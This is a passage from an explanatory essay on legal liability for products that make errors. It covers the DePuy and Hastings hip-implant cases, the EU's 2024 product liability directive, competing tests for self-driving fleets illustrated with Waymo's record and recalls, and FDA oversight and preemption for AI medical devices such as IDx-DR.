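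This choice of definition also affects the development risk defence. DePuy's barrister imagined a drug with a known 1% risk of causing a stroke, which rises to 80% if the patient also takes a second drug. If nobody could have discovered the interaction, the maker has a defence when the defect is defined as the jump to 80%, but not when it is defined as the drug's tendency to cause strokes, which the maker already knew about. Similarly, every developer knows that its models make things up, but it may not know that a new version does so unusually often.

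The claimants relied on a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about pacemakers and defibrillators made by Boston Scientific. Some devices in the affected groups had a fault that could kill the patient, and doctors couldn't tell which without removing them. The pacemakers were 17 to 20 times as likely to fail as normal ones, and the manufacturer had recommended replacing them. The manufacturer argued that liability required proof that a particular patient's device had the fault, but the court held that every device in such a group could count as defective.

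The claimants in that case were German health insurers trying to recover the cost of surgery to replace devices that might have been sound. Andrews read the ruling as confirming that an abnormal risk is a defect, not that every known risk is one. Software makes it easier to group products together, because every copy of a model has the same tendency to go wrong. The remedy would usually be cheaper than surgery too, because people can stop using a chatbot.

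The claimants' alternative argument was that DePuy's hip failed too often. DePuy accepted that this could be a defect in law, and Andrews agreed. The claimants had to show that the implant had a materially greater risk of failing within ten years, judged against the record of comparable hips without metal-on-metal joints that were available when DePuy launched its product in 2002.

Under English law a product can be defective because it fails too often, but the claimants couldn't prove that this metal hip did. They used hip registries, which record when patients have implants replaced, but several other factors could explain a difference in replacement rates. Patients with different implants may differ in age, sex, weight and how active they are. Doctors may have monitored metal hips more closely and so found more problems. Replacements rose in 2010, and a few surgeons had unusually poor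 results.

After a four-month trial, Andrews couldn't conclude that the risk was materially greater. She also found some of the claimants' experts partisan. According to the court's press summary, *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2018), four of the six people whose cases the court examined in detail had not had the reaction.

### When the warnings are stronger than the statistics

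The implant in the UK Supreme Court's *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd and another* (2022) had worse figures. John Hastings received a metal-on-metal hip called the MITCH-Accolade in 2009 and needed further surgery in 2012. According to registry data, the chance of replacement within ten years was 23.2%. In 2000, NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, had set a benchmark of 10% or less.

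The makers' statistician, Robert Platt, found that two surgeons accounted for much of the difference. One had implanted 18 of these hips, 10 of which needed replacing, and the other had implanted 77, 25 of which needed replacing. Without their patients, the rate fell to 14.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.8% to 20.7%. The expert panel that rates implants in Britain accepts a product if its interval includes the benchmark, so this one narrowly passed. That convention favours products with few patients, because their intervals are wide.

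It is also a poor fit for a civil claim, where the claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. An interval of 9.8% to 20.7% would make it very likely that the true rate was above 10%, if nothing else had distorted the figures. But the trial judge thought they were distorted. The patients were younger, more active and more often male than usual, all of which probably raised the rate, and alarming publicity had led surgeons to replace metal hips sooner.

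Hastings had agreed that there was no reliable statistical evidence against the implant. He relied instead on surgeons' concerns, the product's withdrawal and a regulator's alert. The trial judge found this evidence powerful at first sight but insufficient on closer examination, and the Supreme Court upheld his decision. The surgeons were worried about metal hips in general, and failure rates varied widely between brands. The makers had withdrawn the product for commercial reasons, after sales fell from 973 in 2008 to 29 in 2011. The alert cited a replacement rate of 10.7% after four years, but that figure came from the same registry and had the same weaknesses.

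A developer could use the same arguments. If two careless clinics account for most of the harm from its medical tool, it will ask the court to leave them out. If its users are sicker than a rival's, it will say the comparison is unfair. But software is easier to compare than hip implants in one respect, because an expert can put the same 10,000 questions to both tools, while a patient can't have both implants in the same hip. This test controls for differences in who uses each tool, but not for differences in what they do with the answers.

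### Judging an AI system by its average performance

Several legal scholars, including Mark Geistfeld (writing about self-driving cars), Gerhard Wagner and Ruth Janal, have proposed judging AI systems by their average performance instead of by individual failures. This resembles the test English courts apply to artificial hips. Average performance suits AI because machines and people make different mistakes. An AI system may avoid thousands of errors that doctors make and still miss something any doctor would have noticed. If courts compare it with a doctor only on the cases it gets wrong, it will nearly always look defective.

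But a court that judges average performance needs a benchmark, and each of the obvious candidates has a drawback.

| Benchmark (serious errors per million uses) | Is the medical tool, at 200, defective? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses (600) | No | The maker could cut its spending on care to $10m, harm 400 people and still pass |
| The best rival (say 150) | Yes | Every maker except the market leader is liable, and the leader has no reason to improve |
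| The rate with worthwhile precautions (200) | No | The court has to work out what that rate is, as it would under negligence |

An average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 1,000 of the tool's million questions each year concern one rare drug, and its answers seriously harm 100 of the people who ask them. The overall rate could still be 200 per million, but nobody should sell a tool that harms one in ten of the people who ask about a drug. A court would also have to look at the rate for that kind of question. If it divides the questions too finely, though, every error gets its own category with a failure rate of 100%, and the rule becomes per-incident liability again.

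Even with the right benchmark, people harmed by a tool that meets it receive nothing, and the tool's price leaves out the cost of their injuries, as it does under negligence. This matters most when users can't see the risk or do anything about it. While a motorist can compensate for weak brakes by driving slowly, a patient can't easily tell which of a chatbot's answers is wrong. Economists would usually want the maker to bear the cost of that kind of risk.

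Average performance is also hard to reconcile with the European test, which depends on what people are entitled to expect. In the blood case, patients were entitled to expect safer blood than any supplier could provide. Public expectations of AI are a poor guide because some people trust it far too much and others hardly at all. Courts don't have to follow public opinion, but judges have no settled standard to use instead. A maximum error rate published by a regulator would give them one.

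### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the 1985 directive's test of what people are entitled to expect, and does not specify an error rate that makes a product defective. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier products. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.)

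Software now clearly counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whose preamble extends this to AI systems and software used over the internet. The rules don't cover free, open-source software unless somebody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

The preamble also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot developer might argue that the chatbot's answers are information too. The argument seems weak, since the victim would be complaining about the system that generated the answer, but courts haven't settled the question. A federal judge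 in Florida made a similar distinction in 2025, allowing product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app but not over the ideas expressed in it.

The directive covers only some of the losses that AI errors cause. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. They can't claim for purely financial losses, and companies can't claim. The directive wouldn't cover Jake Moffatt's lost bereavement discount or the Munich publishers' complaint.

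Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings protect the maker less than they did in Walters v. OpenAI, because it can't avoid liability just by listing everything that might go wrong. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm's is, courts must also consider any failure to prevent it. A tool for detecting heart attacks might be in the same category, and each missed heart attack would then be evidence of a defect.

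Makers also remain responsible for longer. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability if the defect appeared after the sale. That defense no longer works if the defect was caused by an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software was still under the manufacturer's control. A company that runs its model on its own servers may never give up that control, so it could have to meet the standard of safety that people are entitled to expect today, not the one that applied at launch. But a court can't find a product defective solely because a better one exists, even if the better one is the maker's own upgrade with half the error rate.

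Claimants still have to prove a defect, but the directive requires courts to presume one in several situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has made a plausible case.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use.
- The claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving the defect but shows that one is likely.

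The company can rebut each presumption. The duty to disclose could be the most useful part for claims based on error rates, because it can require the company to compile new documents from existing data. If the request was proportionate, a court could order the company to give someone harmed by the medical tool a count of similar complaints. The claimants in the hip cases had public registries, but there is no such registry for chatbots.

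The outcome of many AI cases may depend on what counts as an obvious malfunction. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle. If a chatbot tells someone to take ten times the safe dose of a drug, a court could well find that equally obvious. The company would then have to show that its product was safe enough despite the error, presumably by producing its overall record. This is close to Cooter and Porat's defence for lapses. If courts refuse to consider the overall record, the rule will be close to per-incident liability.

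Recalls and regulators' warnings count as evidence but don't create a presumption, so a claimant like Hastings would still have difficulty if he had no other evidence. He might do better under the rule for technically difficult cases. The preamble mentions innovative medical devices and machine learning as possible examples, and says a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to benefit from the rule.

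Under the directive, a court must also presume that a defect caused an injury if the injury is typical of that defect. Suppose a court decides that the tool is defective because it harms 200 people per million uses when the acceptable number is 100. Each victim has only an even chance of having been harmed by the excess, which would normally defeat the claim. With the presumption, all 200 could win unless the company showed that particular errors would have happened anyway. The company would owe $20m at 200 injuries and nothing at 100. Liability drops as suddenly as it does under negligence, so a small mistake in the benchmark is expensive.

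EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and they may not make them stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it. The main exception is the development risk defence. Finland and Luxembourg chose not to offer it under the 1985 directive, and countries may keep such rules or remove the defence for particular types of product. An AI developer could therefore be liable in Finland for an error when it would have a defence elsewhere. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, so they would have to rely on existing national law until the new law is in force.

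## Should a self-driving fleet be judged by its record or by each crash?

The claimants in the hip cases had to work out a failure rate from registry data that several other factors had distorted. Self-driving cars offer much better figures, because the operator often owns the whole fleet, knows how far it has driven and has to report its crashes to the US government. After a crash, a court could use that record to decide who pays, or it could ignore the record and ask how the car drove on that occasion, as it would with a human driver. The two approaches lead to different results when a fleet that is much safer than human drivers has a crash that a good driver would have avoided.

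### Judging the fleet

In 2017, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, made the best-known argument for judging a fleet by its record. Other people's driving is little evidence of what one human driver did wrong, but a single operating system drives every car in a self-driving fleet, so any other car in the same position would have done much the same thing. Geistfeld therefore argues that when a fully functioning system crashes, a court should use data from the whole fleet to judge the system's design.

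He sets the threshold at twice the safety of conventional vehicles. A maker meets its duty to design a reasonably safe driving system if its testing before sale shows that the car meets this threshold. It must also warn buyers that some crashes will still happen, and could do so by disclosing the yearly premium that insurers would charge for the car, based on the fleet's data. That is a sensible way to express a small risk, but it informs only the buyer and not other people at risk, such as cyclists.

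Geistfeld wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to turn the testing and disclosure duties into national rules. A maker that followed the rules would meet those tort duties in most states, and the rules would override claims based on them in the rest. Makers would still be liable for several other kinds of failure.

| What went wrong | What the maker faces under Geistfeld's scheme |
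|---|---|
| The system works as designed but crashes | No liability, if it passed the test and the maker gave the warning |
| Hardware fails, such as a sensor | Strict liability |
| A programming error makes the system malfunction | Strict liability |
| A hacker interferes with the system | Strict liability, with some qualification |
| The maker's design or warnings don't ensure safe deployment | An ordinary product liability claim |
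| The design protects passengers at the expense of bystanders | A negligence claim |
| The maker breaks the federal rules | Negligence, which the breach itself establishes |

The scheme depends heavily on the difference between the first row and the third. A mistyped line of code is clearly an error. But much modern driving software learns its behaviour from examples, and a network that misjudges a cyclist's speed may be working as its developers trained it. The cyclist's lawyer will call the mistake a malfunction, while the maker will call it a risk that remains even in a good design.

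### Judging the crash

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose judging each crash instead. When an automated vehicle causes a crash, a court would ask what an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have done to reduce the risk. The maker would pay only if the vehicle did worse than that driver would have.

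Courts already judge motorists by each crash, even those with a spotless record. Geistfeld could reply that a court can measure how carefully a fleet usually drives, so his test works like Cooter and Porat's lapse defence, with the fleet's record as proof of good preparation.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that a fleet should be safer overall than human drivers but give several reasons why that isn't enough. One is that an average can hide careless driving. They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, where every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Few people would excuse the maker for leaving that behaviour in place.

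An average can also hide a shift of harm from one group to another. In their most extreme example, total deaths fall by half, but everyone who still gets hurt is a child getting on or off a school bus. In a milder example, which they quote from the researcher Noah Goodall, a fleet kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They would object to this fleet even though 900 fewer people die, and a European Commission expert report took a similar position in 2020. Geistfeld's negligence claim for designs that favour passengers would cover some of these shifts, but not those the maker never intended or noticed.

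Koopman and Widen also object to the comparison with human drivers. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, so a fleet that keeps to safe roads can have an excellent record without driving well. New cars also have better brakes and safety features than the average car. If automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes and the computer driver causes a few extra, the fleet will have a lower crash rate than the average human-driven car, even though people would have driven the same new cars more safely. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it switched on, after adjustments, although they still did better than the average US vehicle.

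### Waymo's record

The best test of these objections is Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the cars' crash rates next to an estimated rate for human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
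|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or has a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Someone reports any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures include every such crash involving a Waymo, regardless of fault. They imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers, and three serious ones, compared with 58. The company draws the numbers from reports it must file with NHTSA and publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can check them.

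The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police. It doesn't adjust for time of day. The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo acknowledges it can't calculate an equivalent rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

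The risk subsidy probably explains little of the gap. In an earlier study of 25 million miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found about 90% fewer injury claims even compared with the newest human-driven cars. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also criticize the record because the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, which makes it weak evidence of safety on other roads. It is also weak evidence about deaths alone, since Americans drive roughly 74 million miles per death.

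Human drivers' injury rate is ten times Waymo's in San Francisco and about three times Waymo's in Los Angeles. Waymo would pass Geistfeld's twofold test in either city if a court applied it to results on the road. But its overall injury rate could almost triple and it would still pass, so the test gives a company this far ahead no reason to improve.

In broad categories, the data don't show harm shifting to people outside the car. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and they had 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. These totals could still hide a problem affecting a small group, such as children near schools.

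### One crash under both rules

Suppose a car from a fleet with Waymo's record turns left in daylight and hits a cyclist whom any attentive driver would have waited for, causing a $100,000 injury. Under Geistfeld's rule, the maker easily meets the standard, so it pays the cyclist nothing without proof of a malfunction or one of the other failures. Under Koopman and Widen's rule, the maker pays the $100,000, as a human driver's insurer would have.

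The second rule is clearly better for the cyclist. It also gives the maker some credit for the 840 injury crashes the fleet prevented, contrary to the usual objection, because the maker faces fewer claims. If a fleet with this record paid $100,000 for each of its 180 injury crashes, including those that were other people's fault, the cost would be less than 7 cents a mile. Paying only for the crashes that a careful driver would have avoided would cost less.

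The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith expects total crash costs to fall and makers of automated vehicles to pay a larger share of them. Today, drivers and their insurers pay for most crashes, and carmakers pay only for the few that involve a defect. If each injury crash costs $100,000, those caused by human drivers cost about 38 cents a mile. If carmakers now pay 5% of that, an invented figure, they pay about 2 cents. A driverless fleet would cut the total by 82%, to about 7 cents, but if its maker paid all of that, the maker's bill would more than triple. Smith thinks existing product liability law can probably cope with the change.

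Koopman and Widen's rule also leaves a gap in makers' incentives. Driverless cars can see in every direction at once, and some of their sensors work in the dark. If a cheap extra sensor would let a car detect a child whom no human could have seen, a maker that leaves it out owes nothing, because the car has done as well as a careful human driver. Per-incident liability would make the maker pay for the child's injuries, so it would fit the sensor whenever that cost less than the injuries the sensor would prevent.

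The 7-cent estimate also depends on predictable payouts for injuries, and jury awards aren't predictable. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes but needs a driver to supervise it, ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

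In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the blame for a crash on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at $129m, which made Tesla's share about $43m, and added $200m in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla has said it will appeal. Tesla's $243m total, spread over every mile Waymo has driven, would come to 90 cents a mile.

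The verdict isn't a precedent for a driverless fleet, because the jury was dividing blame between a machine and the person meant to be watching it. The claimants argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to make sure they paid attention. Tesla has long published figures showing fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than without, but an average doesn't show whether Tesla should have allowed Autopilot on those roads. Geistfeld's scheme wouldn't have protected Tesla either, since it covers only cars that drive themselves.

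### Recalls despite a good record

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars were designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and an August software release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After the change, a car waiting at a school bus sometimes treated itself as an obstruction and moved off to clear the road.

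NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an investigation the agency opened in October. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Its safety board then looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a formal recall. By then Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

Because nobody was hurt, none of these incidents appears in Waymo's injury statistics. Koopman and Widen's test wouldn't have applied either, because it begins with a crash. The recall happened because federal vehicle law uses a third approach, based on whether one part or behaviour fails too often.

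The leading case is *United States v. General Motors*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1975. Wheels had been collapsing on some GM pickup trucks, many of them carrying heavy camper bodies. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, including foreseeable misuse such as ordinary overloading. The government doesn't have to explain why the part fails. The number of failures only has to be more than trivial, judged by the part's failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. To force a recall, the government must also show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk.

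Under this test, a truck with failing wheels is defective even if its excellent brakes make it safer overall than its rivals. The same reasoning applies to a fleet that passes stopped school buses but has 95% fewer serious crashes. But a recall only requires the company to fix the problem, not to compensate anyone already hurt by it.

The test is harder to apply to driving than to wheels, since it isn't obvious what the comparable part is. Waymo said in December 2025 that its fix had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of illegal passes that Austin's schools recorded that school year, as School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines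 Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reported. But people also drive many more miles in Austin than Waymo does, and a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered.

An incident on 12 January 2026 shows how low a standard the typical driver can set. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. A court would have excused the Waymo if it had compared the car with the others on the street, but not if it had compared it with a careful driver.

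In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). There were 19 in Austin, where one car moved off while a student was crossing, and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

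Two more recalls followed in 2026. NHTSA acknowledged the first over software that could drive cars into standing water on faster roads, and the second over cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. In both cases Waymo limited where or when the cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix. So a recall, unlike a negligence claim, can affect how much a company operates its cars as well as how much care it takes.

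### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries. Critics called for the company's suspension, and NHTSA opened an investigation within a week.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it touched the pedestrian. According to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. Waymo uses this comparison with an attentive human, which is Koopman and Widen's kind of test, when it defends a particular crash, but it cites the fleet's average when it describes its overall safety.

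But the result of that test depends on when the comparison starts. Waymo's model starts when the child appears, with the human driver already travelling at the same speed as the car. NHTSA is asking whether the car was already using appropriate caution, given that it was near a school at drop-off time with children around (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A careful parent might have been driving past that queue at 10 miles per hour when the child appeared.

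NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the Waymo car hit the student where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash.

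Waymo's figures suggest that a driver who had kept to the school-zone speed for another 40 feet might not have hit the girl. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount. Waymo's car slowed from 17 miles per hour to 6, which reduced the square of its speed by 253 (289 minus 36). The square of 15 is only 225, so a car that began braking at 15 instead of 17 would have stopped before reaching the point of impact. This calculation is rough, because the girl was moving too and Waymo's speeds are approximate. Neither agency had published a conclusion by early December 2026.

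Judging each crash separately is more complicated than it sounds. Experts can replay the car's recordings and argue about what a good driver would have seen, but someone still has to decide how cautious a good driver would have been before anything went wrong. Courts have made that decision about human drivers for a century, usually with much worse evidence.

### How Britain combines the two

The UK uses both kinds of test to decide which vehicles may drive themselves. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and making the roads safer with them than without them. The first aim is more demanding than Waymo's comparison because it leaves out drunk and careless drivers. British courts already use the same phrase to define careless driving. The first aim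 also raises the measurement problem that Waymo describes, because nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers alone.

Once the regulator has authorised a vehicle, the company behind it is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the regulator can fine the company or order it to make changes or put right the harm, whatever the fleet's overall record. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

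A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to pay people injured when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Victims don't have to prove carelessness or a defect, but the insurer can pay less if they were partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker.

At that point the insurer has to prove what the victim didn't have to. It would probably claim that the vehicle was defective, and the maker would cite the fleet's record in its defense. The two companies would then be repeating Geistfeld's argument with Koopman and Widen, but after the victim had been paid. Many insurers may not bring such a claim. A company that insures a whole fleet can add the cost of each crash to the next year's premium. The maker then pays roughly according to its error rate, while each victim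 is compensated for a single incident. Waymo, which plans to begin its European service in London and Munich, has brought in Allianz Partners to build its insurance and claims operation there.

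## Should meeting a regulator's error standard protect a company from lawsuits?

Geistfeld's scheme would protect a carmaker from most crash claims once its vehicles had passed a national safety test. American law already gives some medical device makers similar protection. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices before anyone may sell them, and for a small minority of them, its approval also blocks most lawsuits by patients.

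### Setting a standard for an eye test

Two rates describe the accuracy of a diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Raising the cutoff of the chest-pain tool described earlier lowered its sensitivity from 98% to 85% and raised its specificity from about 70% to 95%. A standard has to cover both rates, because a maker can raise either one just by moving the cutoff.

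In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could diagnose a disease without a doctor reading the images. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes and the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye exams, so its maker, IDx, built a test that staff at an ordinary clinic could run.

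*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. Michael Abràmoff founded IDx, which paid for the trial. The company discussed its targets with the FDA beforehand, and an outside contractor locked the software so that IDx couldn't alter it during the study. Staff at ten clinics, who had never photographed eyes before, took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took better pictures of the same 900 patients, and expert readers graded those without seeing the AI's answers.

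| | Target | Floor the trial had to rule out | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

Among the 819 patients with usable results, the system caught 173 of the 198 who had the disease, missed 25, and flagged 65 people who didn't have it. It found 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was in most danger. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases.

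The trial showed convincingly that sensitivity was above 75%, but the true figure could still be below the 85% target. The thresholds were also based partly on how many patients the company expected to recruit. That is a sensible way to plan a trial, but a court deciding whether a product misses too many cases would want to know what it would cost to miss fewer.

A further 33 patients got no result because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. If those ten count as misses, sensitivity falls to 83%. If the clinic sends all 33 to a specialist, as the FDA's instructions allow, sensitivity rises to 88%. The setting matters even more. An almost identical version of the software reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, so the miss rate in clinics was about four times as high.

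The FDA's decision also created rules for later devices of the same type. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the agency's summary, makers must measure sensitivity and specificity, report them with confidence intervals and print certain warnings. The rules set no minimum for either rate. Instead, a rival has to show that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market.

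### What the maker promised

IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, says it assumes legal liability for its AI's performance. In *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*, Robeznieks reports Abràmoff's reasoning that a family doctor who uses the system hands over the diagnosis and shouldn't have to answer for it. The American Medical Association has adopted the same position. The company also carries malpractice insurance for the system, according to *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education*.

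The promise settles who is responsible for a mistake, but it doesn't clearly say which mistakes lead to payment. The trial implies that the system will miss about one in eight people with the disease. If the company paid all of them for the harm that followed, it would be accepting per-incident liability. More likely, a patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and the company would cite its trial results in its defense.

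The promise has limits on the doctor's side too. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports that Abràmoff and his co-authors would make the creator liable only if the clinic used the device properly and for its approved purpose. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff, 2023) adds that AI makers can negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital. Such a cap wouldn't bind the patient, but it could leave the hospital paying the rest.

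### Keeping the standard up to date

A trial tests one version of the software. IDx's original authorisation came with a protocol stating which changes were large enough to need a new FDA review. The review of one update took 181 days, from December 2020 to June 2021, according to 510k Database's *K203629 IDx-DR*. For the next version, which the FDA cleared in June 2022, the company ran the new software on images from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* gives a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Reusing the images makes the comparison between versions fair, since the patients are the same. But a developer that keeps testing against the same images may end up with software that works better on them than on new patients.

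The FDA can now approve changes to a device in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, a maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For example, if the maker of an eye test wanted to support a second camera, it could commit in its plan to run a trial with that camera and release the change only if sensitivity stayed above 85%. The FDA would then be approving an error standard and a way of checking it, while the software itself could change.

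Checks after sale are weaker. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but a patient wrongly told that their eyes are healthy may not find out for years. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, but regulators have had no central way to track how they perform in use, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). The agency has just hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to develop one.

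In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. Its discussion paper grades a device by how independently it acts and how much a wrong output would matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports this approach. For now, the FDA usually knows more about an AI device's error rate when it authorises the device than it does later.

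### When approval blocks a lawsuit

A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the FDA's. Two Supreme Court cases determine how that limits injured patients' lawsuits.

Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside Charles Riegel during a heart procedure. The catheter had been through premarket approval, the FDA's full review for the riskiest devices, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. The Supreme Court held that a jury verdict against the design would amount to a state requirement on top of the FDA's, so Riegel couldn't sue over it. Justice Scalia argued that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, whereas the FDA weighs both. That argument is strong for any product with unavoidable errors, but weaker when the harm emerges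 after approval, because the jury then has evidence that the FDA lacked.

Medtronic v. Lohr (1996) concerned Lora Lohr's pacemaker, which had reached the market by the quicker 510(k) route. Under 510(k), a maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the FDA's review took about 20 hours. The court held that Lohr could sue because the FDA had judged only whether the pacemaker was equivalent and hadn't required any particular design.

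About 97% of authorised AI devices went through the 510(k) process, and well under 1% went through full review. Almost all makers of AI devices can therefore face the same lawsuits as any other manufacturer, although a court may treat the FDA's clearance as evidence in their favour. The maker of a general chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed has no clearance to offer as evidence.

IDx-DR took a third route, De Novo, for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. Its legal position is less certain. The FDA's rules for retinal software dictate some of the warnings, so the company could argue that a patient can't sue it for not giving a different warning. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about tampon labels in 1997. A claim that the software misses too many cases should survive, because the rules set no minimum sensitivity.

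Patients receive much less when a company is protected from lawsuits. Medtronic recalled its Sprint Fidelis heart leads in 2007 because they could fracture. The leads had been through full review, so after Riegel a judge dismissed the main lawsuits, and in 2010 Medtronic settled about 8,000 claims for $268m, or roughly $33,000 each. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson settled about 8,000 American claims over its ASR metal hip, which was cleared through the 510(k) route, for about $2.5bn, or more than $300,000 each. Only part of the gap reflects the legal rule, because the injuries were different and everyone in the hip settlement had needed another operation.

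Even full approval doesn't protect a company that breaks the FDA's requirements, for example by building a device differently from the approved design. An AI maker with full approval could presumably lose its protection if it released an update outside its change plan.

### Why regulation and liability each fall short

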